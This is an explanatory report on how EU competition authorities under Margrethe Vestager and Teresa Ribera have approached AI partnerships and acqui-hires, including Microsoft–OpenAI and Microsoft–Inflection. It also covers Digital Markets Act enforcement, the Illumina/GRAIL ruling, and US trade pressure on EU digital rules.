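# EU competition leadership on AI from Margrethe Vestager to Teresa Ribera

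## Who runs EU competition policy, and what powers do they have over AI companies?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces EU competition rules alongside national authorities in the 27 member states. The competition commissioner, one of the Commission's 27 members, has political responsibility for that work. Margrethe Vestager, a former deputy prime minister of Denmark, held the post from 2014 to the end of November 2024. Teresa Ribera, previously Spain's environment minister, took over on 1 December 2024. Career officials in the Directorate-General for Competition (DG Competition) investigate cases and prepare decisions under the commissioner. The department's head, the Director-General, is a permanent civil servant.

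The EU has no competition law written specifically for AI, so a commissioner who wants to act on an AI company must use three general tools. Merger control covers deals that give one company lasting control of another. The antitrust rules ban anticompetitive agreements (Article 101 of the EU treaty) and abuse of a dominant position (Article 102). The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for a few very large platforms, called gatekeepers. Under all three, the commissioner needs her colleagues' agreement for the most severe decisions.

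### From the case team to the College

Officials do most of the work of choosing cases before the commissioner signs anything. An antitrust case may start with a complaint, a whistleblower's tip or a press report. A case team in DG Competition makes a first assessment and recommends whether to continue. The department's chief economist and policy units comment, and senior management decides, according to the European Union's *Case Prioritisation and Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026), a note to the OECD. The Commission has wide discretion, and may reject a complaint even when it believes the company broke the law, if it thinks its staff's time is better spent on other work.

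If the case isn't dropped, DG Competition eventually asks the commissioner to open formal proceedings. She decides, subject to approval by the Commission's Legal Service. Opening proceedings takes the case away from national authorities and commits staff to it, but doesn't prejudge whether the company broke the law.

Before the Commission rules against a company, the company receives a statement of objections, sees the evidence, replies in writing and can ask for a hearing. The European Commission's *Proceedings for the application of Articles 101 and 102 TFEU* (2021) describes several internal checks. In some cases a second team of officials reviews the whole file and may recommend dropping objections or the case. An independent hearing officer reports on whether the company had a fair chance to defend itself. A committee of national competition authorities gives an opinion on the draft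 decision. The Director-General then puts a proposal to the commissioner, who takes it to the College, the full body of commissioners.

The European Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), require the College of Commissioners to decide by a majority of its members, or 14 of 27. The competition commissioner and the Commission's President, Ursula von der Leyen, have one vote each, but the President also sets the agenda, allocates the portfolios and can require a commissioner to resign. The College makes many decisions in writing without a meeting, and any commissioner can suspend this written procedure with a reasoned request. EU judges can review the College's decisions.

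In practice, the competition commissioner can decide alone whether to open an antitrust case, and she can shape the agenda through speeches and policy proposals, but she can't fine a company or prohibit a contested merger on her own authority. The College of Commissioners can empower her to adopt routine management and administrative acts, and she can delegate that power to the Director-General. Before adopting such an act, she must consider whether it is politically sensitive enough to go to the College, and consult the President if in doubt.

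### Merger control

The legal test is control, which the European Commission's *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021) defines as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business, whether through ownership, contracts or any other means. The change of control must also be lasting. AI partnerships are hard to classify under this test because a large technology company gives an AI developer money, computing power or distribution, often in exchange for access to the developer's models, without buying it outright.

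If there is a change of control, the next hurdle is size. Companies must notify a deal to the Commission if it meets either of two turnover tests:

| | Main test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| Combined worldwide turnover of all the companies | over €5 billion | over €2.5 billion |
| EU-wide turnover of each of at least two companies | over €250 million | over €100 million |
| Turnover in each of at least three member states | no requirement | over €100 million combined, with at least two companies over €25 million each |

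Neither test applies if each company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in one and the same member state.

The requirement in the second row lets AI deals avoid review. A company the size of Microsoft meets the worldwide test on its own, but a second company must also have large European sales, and a young AI developer may have excellent engineers but hardly any revenue.

Under Article 22, a member state can refer a merger below the EU thresholds to the Commission if it affects trade between member states and threatens competition in that state. The Commission used to accept referrals even from states that couldn't review the deal under their own law, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled that out in the Illumina/GRAIL judgment of September 2024. Referrals now depend more on call-in powers, which are national rules that let an authority review a merger below its normal thresholds.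 Such a power may give a state the jurisdiction it needs to refer a small AI deal.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a chatbot start-up, involved all these rules. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, a deal known as an acqui-hire. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), by three DG Competition officials, sets out the Commission's view that this was legally a merger because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position. But the Commission could review the deal only on a referral, and the member states that had requested one withdrew their requests after the judgment. By contrast, the Commission preliminarily concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through their much larger partnership.

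Once a merger is properly before the Commission, the first phase of review normally lasts 25 working days and an in-depth investigation 90 more, with limited extensions, according to the European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework on Competition* (2026). Antitrust cases have no deadline.

### Antitrust rules

The antitrust rules don't depend on control or on a target's turnover, so they can apply to a partnership that falls outside merger control. Officials usually start with a request for information, a formal set of questions with a legal basis, a stated purpose and a deadline, generally at least two weeks away. They can also inspect a company's premises.

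DG Competition used such requests to examine agreements under which phone makers such as Samsung install Gemini Nano, a small Google AI model that runs on the device. According to Kowalski and colleagues, the concern was that the agreements might make it harder for rival models to get onto those phones. Sending questions is an early step and does not mean that DG Competition has found an infringement. Announcements of AI "probes" often describe only this step.

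At the end of an investigation, the Commission can order a company to stop the conduct, accept binding commitments from it without finding that it broke the law, or fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. If competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm before the case ends, the Commission can issue temporary orders, called interim measures. Interim measures became an issue under Ribera in the case over Meta's treatment of rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp.

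### The Digital Markets Act

The antitrust rules require the Commission to prove that particular conduct was illegal. Under the DMA, it has much less to prove. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for listed kinds of service, such as a search engine, an operating system or a social network, and the company must then meet a set of duties. The fine for a breach is again up to 10% of worldwide turnover, rising to up to 20% for a repeated breach.

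AI is not on the DMA's list of services, but Vestager argued at a workshop in June 2024 that the law covers it where a company builds it into a designated service, as Vandenborre reported in *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*. For example, the duties attached to Google Search extend in principle to its AI features, such as AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear in search results. The DMA can also apply to an AI company that offers one of the listed services itself and grows large enough for designation. Kowalski and colleagues conceded that this leaves gaps, since the DMA doesn't cover companies that the Commission hasn't designated, or conduct outside its list of duties. The Commission would usually have to use its other two tools to address a chip maker's contracts or a cloud company's exclusive deal with a model developer.

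### Two portfolios

In her second term, from 2019, Vestager was both competition commissioner and Executive Vice-President for a Europe Fit for the Digital Age. She enforced competition law against technology companies while coordinating the EU's digital policy, which included writing new laws for them. Ribera, Executive Vice-President for a Clean, Just and Competitive Transition, is responsible for climate and industrial change as well as competition. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish commissioner, holds the technology brief.

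The split is most visible in the DMA, which DG Competition enforces jointly with DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. DG CONNECT answers to Virkkunen, so Ribera needs Virkkunen's cooperation to use her most direct instrument against large platforms. Vestager also shared enforcement of the DMA, with Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, who oversaw DG CONNECT for most of her second term. But unlike Vestager, Ribera does not coordinate digital policy as a whole.

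Ribera also started with different instructions from Vestager's. In the mission letter, von der Leyen asked her for a competition policy more supportive of companies growing in global markets. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The new European Commission* (2025) took this as a sign of a change of focus. But mission letters don't usually set antitrust priorities in detail, and much of the agenda was already under way. Modrall, White and Paoli noted in *The Future of EU Merger Review under EVP Ribera* (2024) that finishing Vestager's work alone would have kept Ribera busy. That work included the first full overhaul of the antitrust procedural rules in over 20 years.

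### What the officials contribute

This continuity comes largely from DG Competition. Olivier Guersent, a French official who had run the Commission's financial services department, was its Director-General from January 2020 until the summer of 2025, so he served both commissioners. At the June 2024 workshop he summarized about 120 submissions that companies, academics and others had sent the department about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Respondents saw scarce inputs as the likely obstacle for newcomers, and some warned against regulating too early or too late.

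Three months later the department published the policy brief by Kowalski and colleagues, which drew on the submissions, the workshop, interviews and market investigations then under way. It is the best public account of how the staff think about these markets. Kowalski and colleagues identified five key inputs, and lacking any one of them can shut out a newcomer: data, specialised chips, computing infrastructure, cloud capacity and technical expertise. Licences for high-quality text were expensive enough to deter start-ups without a rich backer. At the end of 2023 buyers had waited nearly 12 months for Nvidia's H100 chip. The wait had since fallen to three or four months, but a single chip still cost up to $30,000 or $40,000, and training a large model takes thousands of them. Running a model is also expensive, whereas serving one more user of an older digital service costs almost nothing.

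From there the brief moves to theories of harm, the accounts of how conduct could damage competition that investigators must eventually prove:

- Large companies could reserve computing power, data or talent for themselves or for a favoured partner.
- They could use a strong position in AI models to distort the markets for applications, for instance by tying a model to a search engine or ranking their own model first.
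- Agreements between competitors could soften the rivalry between them or let them swap sensitive information.
- A company that sells an input and also competes with its buyers could set prices that leave those buyers no margin.
- An established company could buy a young rival to remove a future threat.

The paper also lists possible benefits. A partnership can combine skills to make a product neither side could have made alone, spread technical knowledge, or ease the shortage of an input. The paper's view of AI partnerships depends largely on exclusivity. A start-up that gets cheap computing power and remains free to deal with others adds a competitor, but the same deal may remove one if it includes an exclusivity clause, which stops one party from dealing with the other's rivals.

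The brief also suggests ways to measure market share when revenue is a poor guide, such as counting users, downloads or the volume of text that a model processes. It is useful to a company guessing what investigators will ask, but it isn't law. It carries a disclaimer that its content does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position, and the College of Commissioners never adopted it.

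Linsey McCallum, the deputy director-general for antitrust, became acting head of the department after Guersent retired in August 2025, ending a 33-year career (Irish Examiner, *Clare man chosen to lead European Commission's new elite competition watchdog unit*). The department went about eight months without a permanent head. On 13 April 2026, McCallum wrote to staff that the Commission had appointed Anthony Whelan to the post.

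Whelan, an Irish barrister, led the court defence of the Commission's €497 million antitrust fine against Microsoft as a member of its Legal Service, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Whelan at the Wheel* (2026). He later ran the office of Neelie Kroes, who was competition commissioner and then digital commissioner. His more recent work as von der Leyen's digital adviser, from December 2019 to September 2025, drew more attention. In that role he led early policy work on the DMA. He had been DG Competition's deputy head for state aid for only seven months when he became its head.

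Commentators agreed that President von der Leyen had got the candidate she wanted, but disagreed about whether this was a concern. Kemp, Batohi and colleagues, lawyers at Linklaters, saw the appointment as a clear signal that she expected competition policy to serve Europe's wider economic goals, though not through lower enforcement standards. Freshfields noted that Whelan had already shown willingness to consider negotiated solutions rather than just fines. The competition scholar Marco Colino (2026), in *Von der Leyen's latest move*, reported that Brussels law firms, whose clients pay the fines, were relieved. Dempsey (2026), an advocate at the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, was warier in *Ireland's Whelan Must Prove EU Competition Law Still Has Credibility*. He called the appointment a test of the department's ability to withstand political pressure, and cited a report in the German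 newspaper *Handelsblatt* that DMA fines against Google were on hold at von der Leyen's request.

All of them were writing within about a month of the appointment, so they could judge him only on his earlier career. That career supports more than one reading, since he both defended the Microsoft fine and helped to design the DMA. The stronger reason for concern is how the Commission makes decisions. A Director-General puts forward the proposals on which the commissioner acts, and the President already controls the College's agenda. With a former member of her own office in the post, von der Leyen has a trusted ally shaping the proposals that reach Ribera, as well as control of the agenda when Ribera takes them to the College.

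## What did Vestager say and do about generative AI partnerships?

Vestager spent her last year in office collecting information about AI partnerships while warning that competition authorities had little time to act. The Commission checked whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI and decided that it hadn't. It then tried to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection but lost the legal means to do so. It also questioned several of the largest technology companies under the antitrust rules, but Vestager said a month before leaving office that these deals had not raised enough doubt to open a formal investigation.

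### The case for acting early

On 9 January 2024 the Commission invited comments on competition in generative AI and sent questions to several large technology companies. It was also examining their agreements with AI developers and checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024).

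Microsoft agreed to a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, but the relationship drew far more attention that November, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. According to Stolton (2024), in *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped negotiate Altman's return and at one point offered to hire him and other OpenAI employees. Afterwards, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board.

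In a speech on 19 February, Vestager explained why she was asking questions so early in the life of the industry (European Commission, *Making artificial intelligence available to all*, 2024). She recalled that in the early 2000s, social media, online marketplaces and other web services gave people more choice and better quality. The competition problems came later, and the need to act became clear only around 2014. If AI followed the same path, she said, authorities should phase in control gradually as the markets grew, moving faster than last time but leaving room for the benefits of disruption.

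She doubted that AI would follow that path. The founders of Twitter, Facebook and YouTube had entered markets that no company yet dominated, whereas many of the main AI companies already had power in several markets where AI was likely to matter. Everyone also expected AI to be transformative, while almost no one had foreseen how much social media would change the economy. Vestager didn't explain why this matters, but presumably an incumbent that sees a threat coming has time to buy it, copy it or shut it out.

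Her last reason was that large language models need huge amounts of data, cloud capacity and chips, and that the largest companies can also afford the best engineers. She did not think a few college drop-outs would outperform OpenAI or Google's DeepMind. She therefore expected the disruption to come from inside the existing technology groups, and wanted authorities to act before those groups had determined the outcome.

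An obvious objection to Vestager's argument is that OpenAI was itself a newcomer. She addressed this in passing by calling OpenAI Microsoft's partner. Her argument therefore depends heavily on whether a start-up can take a large company's money and computing power and still compete with it. If it can, the barriers are lower than she suggested. If the money brings the start-up under the large company's influence, she was right that the incumbents would absorb the disruption.

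Vestager proposed working with other authorities, examining whole groups of linked products when assessing mergers, and coordinating competition policy with digital regulation. She also made a political argument, asking whether Europeans wanted their opinion-making to depend on AI systems controlled by "tech oligarchs and their shareholders". She was therefore raising concerns about AI companies' power over democracy as competition commissioner well before Ribera took office.

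That day, Andreas Mundt, head of Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, called merger control of the "utmost importance" and warned specifically about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, as Hirst (2024) reported in *AI’s high barriers complicate disruption from outside Big Tech, Vestager warns*.

A week later Microsoft announced another partnership, this time with Mistral, a French developer less than a year old. The Commission said the next day that it would analyse the agreement, according to Fortune's *Microsoft’s tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review* (2024). Microsoft was investing only €15 million. Mistral got access to Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft could offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers. The Next Web's *EU antitrust case against Microsoft-Mistral deal amounts to ‘decisive influence’* (2024) reported that legal experts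 expected the outcome to depend on whether Microsoft had gained "decisive influence". That was a demanding test for so small an investment.

In April Vestager went further in admitting past mistakes. She told an audience at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that Europe had probably come to the problem of large platforms too late and did not want to repeat the error with AI (Vestager (2024), in *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics*). She cited the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety and other risks of AI systems, as evidence that Europe had moved early this time, but she didn't mention AI partnerships.

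### Microsoft and OpenAI

By then the merger inquiry was nearly over. On 18 April Stolton, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission would not open a formal merger investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. Vestager confirmed the conclusion on 28 June in her closing speech at DG Competition's workshop on generative AI (European Commission, 2024).

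Microsoft had by then invested $13 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI used Microsoft's computing resources to develop its technology, and Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own products. Vestager called this a win for both companies, but said that a partnership must not become "a disguise" for one company to gain a controlling influence over the other. After what she described as a thorough review, the Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

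An investor may supply most of a company's money and computing power without having the decisive influence that merger control requires, so the size of Microsoft's investment couldn't establish whether it had such influence over OpenAI. The company's dependence can still give the investor considerable informal influence, and Nadella's part in Altman's return suggests that Microsoft had some.

Vestager's accounts of how the review started don't quite match. In June she said the 2023 investment, Altman's firing and the observer seat had led the Commission to look into the relationship. In September she said DG Competition had been examining the question of control even before the firing, which makes the department look less reactive.

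Because the Commission found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, it could not review their partnership as a merger unless the relationship changed. It could still apply the antitrust rules, which don't depend on control. The finding helps in one respect, because Article 101 covers agreements between independent companies, so the companies' contract could still infringe it. But the Commission would have to show that particular terms harmed competition, which is narrower than a merger review of the whole relationship.

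DG Competition had already sent formal requests for information to Microsoft, Google, Facebook, TikTok and others in March. After reading the replies, it prepared further questions about exclusivity clauses in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and officials planned to ask Microsoft's rivals about the effects (Stolton, 2024, *The EU plans to grill Microsoft rivals about the $13 billion*). Rivals might object because OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing power, and the exclusive contract kept other cloud companies from competing to supply it. Microsoft welcomed the finding on control and said it would answer further questions.

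Vestager also announced the questions about Google's Gemini Nano arrangement with Samsung, and linked them to a wider concern that small developers might train good models and still fail to reach users. She said the Commission was conducting other preliminary antitrust investigations in AI-related markets, but did not name them. Ribera inherited both the Microsoft–OpenAI and Google–Samsung inquiries, neither of which had become a formal case.

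### In principle, good for competition

In the June speech Vestager said that the Commission generally considered AI partnerships pro-competitive, because they gave small developers what they needed to build their systems. But less than a month later, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* that large companies could use partnerships to undermine or co-opt competitive threats. Her co-signatories were the heads of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Federal Trade Commission and the US Justice Department's antitrust division. They accepted that some partnerships might do no harm, but wanted to make sure that none sidestepped merger enforcement. The statement did not commit the four authorities to joint cases, and each kept its own powers and made its own decisions.

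Vestager gave her fullest account on 30 September, at a webinar hosted by the French competition authority. In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, Vestager (2024) named three risks that largely matched those in her staff's policy brief: large companies could control the inputs that AI developers need, control the distribution of AI applications, or buy young rivals to remove future competition. She grouped predatory hiring with the third risk. In predatory hiring, a company hires a competitor's key AI staff to shut that competitor out.

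Even so, she repeated that the deals were in principle pro-competitive. She said Microsoft's investments in OpenAI did not change the market's structure enough to merit merger review, as long as OpenAI stayed independent and could choose other or additional partners.

The second of those conditions is in tension with the exclusivity clauses that DG Competition was asking about, because such clauses limit a company's freedom to choose other partners. The two are not strictly contradictory, since a company can give up its choice of cloud provider and still control its strategy. But the benefit Vestager saw in the partnership depended partly on a freedom that the contract restricted, and only the antitrust inquiry could establish how much that restriction mattered.

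### Microsoft and Inflection

With OpenAI the Commission had found no merger. With Inflection it found one, but had no power to review it.

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced it had hired two of Inflection's three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, to work on its Copilot assistant and other consumer AI. Inflection also licensed its technology to Microsoft and reportedly waived any legal claims over the hiring of its staff. It had been developing its own foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, and a chatbot called Pi that offered emotional support and advice. The company said it would now focus instead on an AI studio for corporate customers.

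In a statement of 18 September, the European Commission (2024) cited this change of business, along with Microsoft's ability to take over Inflection's market position, as a reason for treating the deal as a merger. This meant that a company could no longer assume it would escape merger control by hiring a rival's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the rival.

The deal was too small for the EU thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. In July, after questioning both companies, the Commission decided that the deal met the criteria for an Article 22 referral and invited member states to request a review. Seven did, including the Netherlands. The Dutch competition authority (ACM) feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer, leaving consumers and businesses with fewer chatbots to choose from, according to its *European Court of Justice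 takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*.

The Commission had until 19 September to accept or reject the requests. On 3 September the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about cancer tests.

### What the Court took away, and what it left

Illumina, a US genetic analysis company, had announced in September 2020 that it would buy Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no turnover, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor those of any member state. After a complaint, the Commission invited member states to refer the deal for review. France did, and Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands, Iceland and Norway joined the request, though none of them could have reviewed the deal under its own law.

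In the Illumina-Grail case, the Commission relied on a revised approach to Article 22 that it had adopted in March 2021 to catch acquisitions of promising companies with little revenue. The EU's lower court accepted this approach, but the Court of Justice rejected it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), companies must be able to work out easily whether an authority will examine their deal, and which one, and the merger-review thresholds guarantee that certainty. On 6 September, the Commission withdrew its decisions in the case, including a €432 million fine on the companies, according to Mondaq.

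The Commission had followed the same steps with Inflection, sending a letter to invite referrals of a deal that fell below every threshold. All seven states that had asked for a referral withdrew their requests, and the Commission took no decision.

After the judgment, a state can still refer a deal that it has power to review, whether under a call-in power or a threshold based on market share or the price of the deal. Vestager added that a state with no merger control rules, such as Luxembourg, can also refer one. On the day of the judgment, she pointed out that several states had introduced call-in powers in recent years, so more deals could already be referred than when the Commission took up the Illumina deal.

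Those possibilities were of little use for Inflection. The Dutch authority had no call-in power, and used the case to ask for one. Germany does have a threshold based on price, and the Bundeskartellamt examined the deal after the Commission dropped it. It agreed that the deal was in effect a takeover and put the price above €400 million, which met the German threshold. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few German users, so the authority closed the case on 29 November (Bundeskartellamt, *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024). A young AI company may be worth a great deal before it has many customers in any one country, so a price threshold may not cover its acquisition either.

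Vestager also pointed to the Court's Towercast judgment of March 2023. TDF, the main operator of France's terrestrial television network, had bought a competitor, Itas, in a deal below the EU and French merger-review thresholds. Towercast, another competitor, complained that TDF had abused a dominant position. The Court held that national authorities and courts can use the ban on abuse of dominance to examine such a deal, even though nobody reviewed it beforehand. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-449/21* (2023) requires them to establish that a buyer already dominant in a market has substantially impeded competition there by taking over another company.

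This test is hard to meet. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Court of Justice confirms that national authorities can review ex post* (2023) notes that the purchase must leave only competitors whose behaviour depends on the dominant company, so strengthening that company isn't enough. The company must also have been dominant before the purchase. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft/Inflection* (2025) nevertheless describes the approach as a potentially important tool against acqui-hires. To use it against Microsoft over Inflection, an authority would first have had to prove that Microsoft was dominant in chatbots or foundation models. ChatGPT's users would have been the obvious evidence, but the Commission had just concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Vestager preferred review before a deal closes because she considered it quicker, more effective and more predictable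 for companies.

### Should she have moved faster?

Civil society groups urged the Commission to go beyond inquiries and intervene swiftly, in a joint submission described in SOMO's *Prevent Big Tech’s takeover of genAI*. They made much the same argument as Vestager, that regulators had been late with the platforms and the companies that won then now controlled the chips and cloud services that AI developers need. Unlike her, they also wanted new powers, including a tool for investigating whole markets and a presumption against acquisitions by dominant companies, which would then have to justify their deals. They also wanted the Commission to be able to examine minority stakes, which the decisive influence test misses.

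They were right that the law has a gap. The EU has no equivalent of the UK's "material influence" test, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examine deals that give an investor less than control. In its Inflection review, the CMA treated ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's activities because Microsoft's first investment in 2019 had given it material influence over OpenAI, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*.

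A wider power may not have changed the results in 2024. The CMA found that the Inflection deal was a merger within its jurisdiction but cleared it. Inflection had a very small share of UK visits to chatbot sites, had struggled to keep its users, and offered features that competitors could easily copy. In March 2025 the CMA also closed its inquiry into OpenAI after finding that Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal* (2025). The CMA has broader powers than the Commission and blocked neither deal, which suggests that the Commission lost little by being unable to review the Inflection deal, though a deal involving a stronger start-up could escape review in the same way.

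The industry worried about too much enforcement. Vandenborre reported that a panel at the June workshop, which included lawyers from Google and Mistral, agreed that authorities should see partnerships as pro-competitive and that heavy enforcement might deter large companies from forming more of them. Both companies had an interest in saying so, since Google had invested $2 billion in the AI developer Anthropic and Mistral had just taken investment from Microsoft. But Vestager accepted the first point, as did Kowalski and colleagues, though they also warned that partnerships could make small developers dependent. The main disagreement was over how closely authorities should police the terms of partnerships.

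Vestager defended her pace by saying that authorities had to understand the industry before they could fix its problems without stifling innovation. In June she said they were still at an early stage of learning what they needed to know. In her end-of-term interview, *Beware ‘whatever it takes’ approach in policing AI revolution* (Crofts and Newman, 2024), she said that existing merger law was "sufficiently flexible" to deal with AI partnerships, and that it was too soon for guidelines because there had been few formal cases.

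The defence is reasonable for the antitrust inquiries, because Vestager left only eight months after the March questions and opening a case without evidence of harm would have helped nobody. It is weaker on the law, because the Inflection deal showed that an acqui-hire could count as a merger but that the Commission might still be unable to review it. Vestager knew this, and said in September that the Commission was considering how to review such deals in future.

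In her first speech of the year, in February, Vestager said that the window for shaping AI markets was closing. In her last interview, in October, she saw no need to change the rulebook and was content to wait for more cases before writing guidelines. These positions are in tension, since either waiting was risky or she had overstated the urgency in February.

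## How did the competitiveness agenda and US trade pressure change what the commissioner says?

Teresa Ribera took office with instructions to help European companies grow, and within weeks faced a US administration that treated EU technology rules as a trade barrier. On mergers, she accepted much of the case for larger companies but insisted she wouldn't protect them from competition. Her language on technology companies hardened, and by 2026 she was presenting enforcement as a defence of democracy and European sovereignty. There is much less evidence that US pressure changed the Commission's decisions, though some came late.

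### What von der Leyen asked for

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness in September 2024, at von der Leyen's request. He blamed the EU's productivity gap with the US largely on its weakness in digital technology, and estimated that closing the gap would take an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year. A company often has to pay for research, networks or computing long before it earns anything from them, and a larger company can spread the cost over more customers. Draghi wanted merger control to take more account of this advantage of scale. He proposed an "innovation defence", which would let merging companies argue that their deal would produce enough innovation to outweigh the harm to competition.

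In her mission letter to Ribera, von der Leyen turned that recommendation into a mandate to update the merger guidelines, as the law firm De Brauw (2026) noted. She asked for "a new approach to competition policy" but also for stronger and faster enforcement, according to *A new approach to competition policy* (2025), a law-firm review of Ribera's first year.

Ribera accepted the case for reform before she took office. She told the European Parliament in written answers that merger control should give "the right weight to the EU economy's needs", as reported in PYMNTS's *Incoming EU antitrust chief advocates stronger support for European firms*. But in an interview for ION Analytics' *European champions, innovation, sovereignty debates mark ‘complicated’ 2025* (2025), she accused some of Draghi's admirers of "cherry picking" the recommendations that seemed to justify weaker competition and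 ignoring his call for a deeper single market.

Ribera told López Plana (2026), in *Teresa Ribera*, that telecoms, energy and financial companies struggle to grow mainly because they still face 27 national markets. A merger between two companies in the same country doesn't solve that problem. At an event in early 2026 where Vestager introduced her, Ribera complained that some would-be champions want to consolidate in a small market to gain size and profits, which doesn't mean they will compete abroad (Forum Europa's *EVP Ribera argues that fostering EU champions capable of global success*).

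### A first speech about investment

Ribera gave her first speech as competition commissioner on 9 December 2024, to a conference of competition lawyers and economists in Brussels. She mentioned AI once, in a list of technologies changing how people buy, sell and compete. Her main subject was investment. She repeated Draghi's warning of an "existential challenge" and said public money would never be enough to meet it.

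She then used Draghi's concern to defend competition policy. She argued that private investors won't risk their money in a market where one company has a monopoly or gets unfair subsidies, so strong enforcement encourages the investment Europe needs. Shielding European companies from competition "would be a trap", she said, because it would raise prices and weaken the companies (Ribera (2024), in *Speech by Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera in the Annual CRA Brussels Conference*).

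The argument is incomplete because, although investors dislike entering a market that someone else has monopolised, they may be happy to fund a company that expects to gain market power itself. Telecom companies that want to merge say higher returns would let them invest more. Whether that is true varies from deal to deal, which is one reason the merger guidelines became so contentious.

### The US case against the rules

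President Trump returned to office six weeks after that speech. His administration argues that the EU's digital rules discriminate against American companies and work like taxes or trade barriers. It has repeatedly threatened to retaliate:

- On 21 February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. The accompanying White House fact sheet named the DMA.
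- On 25 August 2025, he threatened "substantial additional tariffs" and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory.
- On 5 September 2025, after the Commission fined Google, he threatened a Section 301 investigation, a US procedure that can lead to tariffs.
- On 24 November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, visiting Brussels, linked relief from US steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.
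- On 16 December 2025, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral among others.

Most of these threats came after the EU and the US had reached a trade deal in July 2025.

The main evidence that the DMA discriminates against American companies is that six of its seven gatekeepers are American or American-owned. But the law selects companies by size and importance, and few European platforms are large enough to qualify. American companies can also benefit from it. The start-up investor Y Combinator urged Trump not to retaliate against the DMA, PYMNTS reported. The Commission has also pursued European companies under ordinary antitrust rules during Ribera's term, opening a case against SAP and fining the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for collusion, including an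 agreement not to hire each other's staff.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, made a broader criticism in Budapest on 19 March 2026. He said that the DMA shows "hostility toward American firms" and treats size itself as harmful, and that badly applied competition law can leave everyone worse off. Ribera can't answer the charge about size by showing that she treats companies of every nationality alike.

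### From cooperation to sovereignty

In Florence on 12 September 2025, Ribera said that "soft" enforcement, such as regulatory dialogue and binding commitments, was "equally important" to fines. Some commentators took this as a sign that politics was softening enforcement. A lawyers' briefing on Mondaq (2025) disagreed, noting that she had announced a €2.95 billion fine on Google a week earlier and that the Commission had often accepted commitments from technology companies before she took office. She also had a practical reason for preferring commitments, since negotiation can change a company's behaviour quickly, whereas a fine may come years after the damage. The briefing added that the Commission has more say over the details while negotiating than after issuing a prohibition.

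Ribera's tone was sharper by late November, when she called the renewed US pressure on digital rules "blackmail", according to a Politico report listed in Mayer Brown's *Europe Daily News* (2025). On 9 December, at the same annual conference where she had given her first speech a year earlier, she said it was her duty to enforce competition law and the DMA "even in times of weaponisation of trade" (extract in European Commission, 2026). She also gave AI more attention than she had the year before. She promised to protect publishers and other creators from unfair trading practices and to keep AI markets competitive, according to CRA (2025), the consultancy that hosted the event.

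On 12 March 2026, in Berlin, Ribera said her officials were examining "the entire AI stack", all the layers an AI product depends on, from energy, chips and cloud to data, models, applications and distribution. She warned that large companies could use several of those layers to entrench their power (PYMNTS). New investigations at several layers supported her claim to be examining the whole stack, though Hirst and Crofts (2026), in *AI stack sees EU plot intervention at almost all levels*, saw some notable gaps.

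In the same speech, Ribera said that competition enforcement can complement political priorities, but that parliaments decide what those priorities are. This limit on her role gives her a reason to refuse both a US demand to drop a case and a European demand to approve a merger for the sake of industrial policy.

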